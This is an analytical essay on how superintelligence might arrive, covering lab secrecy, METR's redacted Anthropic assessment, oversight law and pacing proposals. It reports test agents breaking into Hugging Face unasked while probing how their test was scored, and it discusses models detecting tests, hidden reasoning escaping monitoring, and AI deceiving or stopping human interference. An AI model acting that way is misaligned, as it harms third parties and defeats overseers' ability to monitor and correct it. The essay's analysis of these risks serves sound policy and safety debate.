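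These figures also suggest how much secrecy can slow the spread of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI hid o1's full chain of thought from users, partly for competitive reasons, but DeepSeek still published a reasoning model within months. OpenAI had already shown that RL could make a language model reason, which may have been the most useful thing for a rival to learn. Secrecy probably does more to slow the spread of the many small improvements that nobody advertises. In the NanoGPT contest, most of the speed-up came from ideas the contestants found elsewhere, so small groups would progress much more slowly if the large labs and universities stopped publishing.

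Secrecy also makes forecasting harder, because forecasters usually have to work from released models. If time horizons keep doubling every 89 days and a lab keeps a model for six months before releasing it, its best internal model could have about four times the time horizon of its best public one. Forecasters can allow for a constant delay by shifting the curve. This correction fails when progress speeds up or labs start holding models back for longer, because the change appears in public data only months later.

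thezvi quotes an estimate by the forecaster Peter Wildeford that companies use their models with something like 10,000 times more compute than ordinary users do. If so, even an identical public model can give outsiders a poor idea of what the company can achieve with it.

### The redactions in METR's report on Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in pace, shows that an outside group can learn a lot about a lab while the public may see little of it. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, but METR could state that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended on the removed information.

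METR submitted about 100 pages. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks and the detailed description of the data it had seen. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

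Anthropic also kept some information from METR itself. According to thezvi's extracts, the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases the company withheld relevant information that it judged too sensitive to share. The Indian Express adds that the names METR received for the unreleased models, such as "Model 2", were not Anthropic's internal code names.

METR complained that the public now has to rely on METR's judgement more than it considers ideal. By METR's own standard, the report does not achieve "evidence transparency", as the German version on uncutnews.ch explains. The problem is worse because much of the hidden evidence, METR writes, had several plausible interpretations, and members of its team disagreed about them. Outside experts, who cannot see this evidence, might well have interpreted it differently.

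Sam McCandlish of Anthropic accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In his statement, which ETV Bharat reproduces, he said the information was redacted because it is "commercially sensitive" and because publishing exactly what drives the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the risks that worry METR.

The second reason is serious, but it applies more to some kinds of information than to others. A training recipe would help a rival much more than a single figure for how fast Anthropic's methods are improving, though separate figures for pretraining and RL could show rivals where to look. The reason is also strongest if methods matter a great deal, since a roadmap is of little use to a company that mainly lacks chips. The redactions are therefore weak evidence that Anthropic considers its ideas valuable, although any company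 might routinely protect such information.

The labs also conceal the evidence most useful for the scaling dispute. METR's full analysis estimated how much of the acceleration came from compute, data and better algorithms. The public version rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause but leaves out most of the evidence about data and algorithms. Only a few people can read the full analysis, which is the best measurement yet of what ideas contribute at a leading lab.

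Companies can also withhold evidence without redacting anything. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, notes that Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions. But the risk report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey, and gave readers only summaries of the results. METR did not assess whether omitting the evidence was appropriate.

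Anthropic's August 2026 risk report had a public and a private version, and METR read both. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI was speeding up Anthropic's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

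The two versions give nearly the same estimate, but someone who read only the public one would think Anthropic had ruled out a twofold speed-up, when it had privately called one plausible. METR told the press that the public report understated the acceleration overall. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but said those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

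Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, then asked for the full report. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December and repeated both of McCandlish's reasons (White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). In a reply with the same title, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercial secrets, but saw none for withholding them from a committee that has to judge the risks to the country.

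Byrne has the stronger argument, because neither of Anthropic's reasons explains why a small group could not read the report in confidence. It is less clear how much the committee would learn from it. METR's specialists needed 11 weeks and long discussions with Anthropic's staff to interpret the evidence, and were still uncertain at the end. A government body with technical staff, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, would be a more suitable reader.

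### What the law requires and what evaluators can see

Few laws would force a company to reveal such evidence. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest must publish their approach to catastrophic risk and regularly send summaries of the risks from models they use internally to the state. They may redact trade secrets from what they publish, but must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. The law does not require them to publish their training methods.

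The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of general-purpose models to document their training techniques, main design choices and compute, and to give this information to the EU's AI Office on request. Officials must keep it confidential. This is close to what Byrne wanted from Anthropic. However, the duty applies to models on the European market, so it may not cover a model that a lab uses only for its own research.

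Staff can reveal what documents leave out, but at some risk. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after Vox reported it. California's law now protects employees who report a catastrophic danger, but mainly those whose job is to assess or manage such risks. A researcher who invented a secret training method might have to rely on more general protections. Compartmentalisation adds to the risk, because if only 20 people know about a project, the company can easily guess who talked.

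Byrne's committee has found similar weaknesses in Britain. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that former employees told the committee about contracts and financial penalties that discourage staff from raising concerns. The committee concluded that whistleblowers have too little protection. It also heard that independent evaluators have no guaranteed access to the companies' models, and noted that the AI Security Institute depends on voluntary cooperation. It wants a new regulator with legal powers, and safeguards that apply while companies are still developing a system.

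The companies' own answer to this problem is to embed outside evaluators. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that in October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk teams. The arrangement is separate from the November report and has better publication terms. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, and it may demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

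Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison flatters Anthropic, which chooses its own evaluators, whereas bank examiners work for the government and a bank can't ask them to leave. Most of Anthropic's evaluators also get much less access than METR. SecureBio, a biosecurity group reviewing one chapter of the August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. CNA also reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaking trade secrets.

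Even METR's embedded staff can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. The first two matter little for judging how fast AI is improving, but the architecture could matter a great deal. If scaling alone is missing an idea, a new architecture is one of the most likely candidates. METR's staff might see its effects in an internal model's scores without being able to learn what had changed.

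## What each route would mean for danger and warning time

Whether superintelligence comes from scaling, a new method or automated research affects how much warning people would get and which safety methods would still work. The route matters less for whether AI can do harm, because systems well short of superintelligence already have. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

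The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same tendencies could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His timeline is a guess, but AI systems have already shown these tendencies, and he acknowledges milder incidents at other companies, including his own. Developers could at least study this failure before a more capable system did serious damage. They may not get that chance if capability jumps sharply from one system to the next.

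### How the routes compare

| | Scaling | New method | Automated research |
|---|---|---|---|
| How sudden | Years of build-up, with jumps in particular skills | Possibly months after the first impressive system | Steady or very sudden, depending on the feedback loop |
| Who could do it | A few companies, until costs fall | Possibly a small group, then any large lab | Labs with the best models and many chips |
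| What overseers could see coming | Data centres and chip orders | Little before the first demonstration | Little, unless labs reveal how they use their own models |
| Whether safety methods carry over | Most likely, but monitoring is getting harder | Least certain | Uncertain, because the AI may change the method |

A company that wants to train a much larger model has to arrange chips and power well in advance, so overseers can know about the training run before it starts. They get much less notice of what the model will be able to do. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI had given its models open mathematics problems for over a year before an upgraded one began answering long-standing questions one after another. More developers could also build such models if the cost of doing the same job kept falling as fast as Genewein and colleagues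 estimate.

With a new method, the first public sign might be a system that already works. Sutskever told Patel that rivals would see that something different is possible, but not how it works, and would start searching. He thinks several such systems will most likely appear at roughly the same time. That would make it harder for one company to dominate, but overseers would have to deal with several unfamiliar systems at once.

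Automated research could lead to a new method too. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks it could produce a rush of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and doubts that safety research would speed up enough to keep pace. According to Free Press Journal, he also expects current methods of auditing models to work less well, and models to become more aware of when someone is testing them. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is concerned in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* that reading a model's chain of thought may reveal less as advanced models do more of their computation without writing it out.

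Noahpinion, an economics blog, questions whether an intelligence explosion would be any more dangerous than the current pace of progress, since AI went from failing at addition to solving famous open problems in about three years. Most people might not notice the difference, but it matters to overseers, because tests of the last model are a reasonable guide to the next one when progress is steady.

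### Yudkowsky and Soares: no safe route with present methods

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Developers adjust a model's parameters until its outputs score well rather than writing its goals directly, and many different goals could produce the same good scores. Those goals would lead to different behaviour once the system had options that it lacked in training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to how evolution gave people a taste for energy-rich food, but people now buy sweeteners that contain no energy. A superintelligence with strange goals would still need resources and would have reason to stop people from interfering, and if it succeeded, nobody would be left to correct the mistake.

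Yudkowsky and Soares think the route makes little difference to the outcome, since automated research or a new kind of neural network would still produce an AI with goals that nobody had chosen. They therefore propose both international monitoring of anyone with more than about eight of the best chips of 2024 and a ban on publishing research into more efficient methods.

Critics reply that strange goals are possible but not inevitable. They argue that a model pretrained on human text has learned in detail what people value, so later training only has to make it act on what it has learned. Developers can also practise on weaker systems. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a method can work on every system too weak to take over and still fail on the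 first one that is strong enough.

Neither side has settled this. The Hugging Face attack shows that present training can leave dangerous tendencies in place, but it does not show that better training would fail to remove them. Amodei says he believes AI can be built safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain why he believes this or how he would find out he was wrong. The book's argument is a good reason to distrust a model's behaviour in tests, but it does not establish that disaster is nearly certain.

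### Byrnes: a sudden arrival without human habits

In *Foom & Doom*, Steven Byrnes argues that the danger depends heavily on the route. Language models get most of their behaviour from imitation, he says, because pretraining turns what people wrote directly into what the model does, so they tend to plan tasks roughly as a person would. A brain-like system would instead learn to do whatever brings reward. Byrnes knows of no reward that would reliably make it care about people, and he expects that by default it would deceive them whenever that helped it.

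It could also arrive with almost no warning. If his guess of at most 30 person-years is right, a team of 30 could get from the first impressive system to superintelligence within a year, and governments would have spent the years before that preparing for language models.

Some reply that human brains already learn this way and most people care about others, so suitable drives must exist. Byrnes agrees and studies human social instincts, hoping to copy them, but this work is unfinished. Others doubt that brain-like AI would arrive so suddenly. Almost six years passed between the transformer and GPT-4, and a brain-like method might need as much engineering. Byrnes expects it to need much less compute, but nobody can test either view without a working system.

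The contrast with language models is also weakening as developers use more RL, which rewards results rather than resemblance to human writing. The hard-to-read reasoning of DeepSeek's R1-Zero was an early sign of this. Scaling RL could gradually remove the advantage that Byrnes sees in current models.

Sutskever is more hopeful about a new method. He suggested to Patel that models may learn human values unreliably for the same reason that they generalise badly elsewhere. If so, the missing principle might make AI safer as well as more capable. But a system that generalised well would understand what people want and still might not share their aims. Sutskever says nobody can yet answer the question.

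### Gradual release and slow adoption

Sutskever told Patel that he favours gradual release mainly because people, including most AI researchers, find it hard to imagine a much more powerful system, and seeing one would affect them far more than reading an essay about it. He expects AI companies to become much more cautious, and governments to act, once AI feels powerful. He still sees some merit in working towards superintelligence without selling anything first, because this protects a company from market pressure, but even then he would release the result in steps.

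Patel added that aircraft and the Linux operating system became safer mainly because people used them, found faults and fixed them. This works when faults are survivable and each version resembles the last. It also applies only to systems that a company releases. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test, so a slower product launch would not have prevented the attack.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect society to have decades to adapt to AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that an invention changes the world only after companies build products with it and organisations change how they work. Both steps are slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous and regulators demand evidence. They would therefore put more effort into defences against misuse and accidents than into restricting who can have AI.

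Noahpinion replies that adoption often speeds up once a technology becomes useful enough, as happened with electric power in factories. A more serious problem is that an AI company can use a new model in its own research the day the model's training ends. Slow adoption elsewhere might protect jobs for years, but it would do little to slow automated research or contain a dangerous system inside a lab.

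### Bengio: intelligence without agency

Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, wants developers to avoid building superintelligent agents. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" with one part that generates theories to explain the data and another that weighs those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system would have no goals of its own in the world. It could help scientists, and it could check an ordinary agent by estimating the risk of each action and blocking any above a set limit. Bengio expects its estimates to improve with compute, so scaling would help make this design safer.

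An obvious objection to Bengio's design is that customers want agents. Anyone with a good enough predictor could also build an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal and then taking that action. Using the system to check agents' actions also has limits. If it allowed every action with less than a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm, agents that took ten million actions a day could still cause up to ten serious harms a day on average. The proposal would reduce the danger most if governments also restricted agents, which the design cannot do by itself.

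### What a compute threshold assumes

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Regulators like compute because a company can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. The rule assumes that dangerous capability requires a lot of training compute, and that this amount stays roughly constant.

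Reinforcement learning (RL) weakens the first assumption. The Act counts all compute used to improve a model before release, including RL, but a small amount of RL can add a lot of capability. DeepSeek trained the base model for R1 with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and the RL for R1-Zero added very little to that. The total was about a third of the EU threshold, yet the result was one of the first models to reason well.

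Compute used after release doesn't count towards the threshold, although it can greatly increase what a model achieves. OpenAI's agents wrote 130 billion tokens while working on the Navier–Stokes problem. If, for illustration, their model used 100 billion parameters for each token, writing that text would have taken about 3 × 10²² operations, or 0.3% of the threshold.

Algorithmic progress undermines the second assumption. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If methods improve threefold a year, a developer could match GPT-4 with fewer than 10²⁵ operations after eight months, and with about 2.5 × 10²³ after four years. By Byrnes's figures, 13 years of brain-like learning would take 1/250 of the threshold compute.

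The threshold still identifies the companies most likely to reach superintelligence by scaling, since the largest known training run used 50 times as much compute. That makes it useful for deciding which companies to examine first. A model below the threshold may still be dangerous, but the Commission can change the figure or designate a model that falls below it.

### What regulators could measure instead

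OpenAI has proposed measuring intelligence by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Its logarithm is the average loss that scaling laws predict. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki reports a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. That drop is equivalent to narrowing the choice of next token from 2.7 equally likely options to 2.2. These figures can't be compared with Chinchilla's, which came from different text. Unlike a compute threshold, perplexity would still identify a model that reached the same loss with less compute. A METR employee, speaking personally in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, called it "directionally much better than just compute" for that reason.

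Perplexity misses most of what developers add after pretraining. thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, despite almost three years of progress between them. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reports that Pachocki himself lists this problem and two others, which are that labs using different data are hard to compare and that the lowest possible loss is unknown. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief also objects that the labs' scores aren't directly comparable. The score also doesn't show which abilities a model will have. A fast learner like Sutskever's eager 15-year-old might predict internet text badly and still be more dangerous than any present model.

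Tests of dangerous skills measure the danger more directly, and developers can run them during training and again after adding tools and inference compute. The tests fail if the model performs below its ability or if nobody thought of the right test. Overseers of automated research would need to know how fast a lab's methods are improving and how much of the work AI does. Secrecy makes both hard to check from outside the lab.

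### What the pacing proposals would slow

In his September essay, Amodei asked the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities without stopping training or research. His follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes a law with a "speed limit" on self-improvement. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a lab would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work. This would slow automated research without limiting compute. If a lab finished such a model every six months, a 90-day wait would keep the newest one out of capability research about half the time, but the lab could keep using the previous one.

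He would also let regulators block the training or use of a model that passed a capability threshold unless its safety had improved to match. Diario TI reports that he prefers this to limits on compute but gives no specific thresholds. Such a rule could stop a large training run, which would slow scaling and research that depends on it.

Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. At the industry's usual rate, effective compute grows by a factor of about 1.3 in that time. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues and will make up for part of the delay. The company also waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to advance capabilities. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't verify either measure, because Anthropic sets the dates and decides what counts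 as safety work. The blog accepts that the company did postpone something, since its prospectus mentioned the delay and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

OpenAI's plan would limit how far AI may surpass people, so it could restrict both larger training runs and better methods. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes that labs pass each capability threshold only after showing that their safeguards are sufficient, starting with the ability to monitor the model. Pachocki has not set the first limit. According to Diario TI, the plan relies on standards agreed between companies and gives government no specific role. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether companies competing for customers and investors should police themselves at all.

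Elon Musk thinks research is unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities would slow neither compute nor research. It might reduce misuse, but it would also leave outsiders with less warning of what the labs can do. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would instead ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

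Noahpinion argues that pacing can't prevent an intelligence explosion. Halving the rate of progress might delay it only from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. This is a fair criticism of plans that only slow everything down. A rule that holds labs at a threshold until they can monitor their models could gain more time. Even two years would be valuable if safety researchers used them well.

Amodei's law would apply only to frontier companies. It could slow a large lab whichever route the lab took, but the small group Byrnes has in mind would be exempt until its system was already among the most capable in the world.
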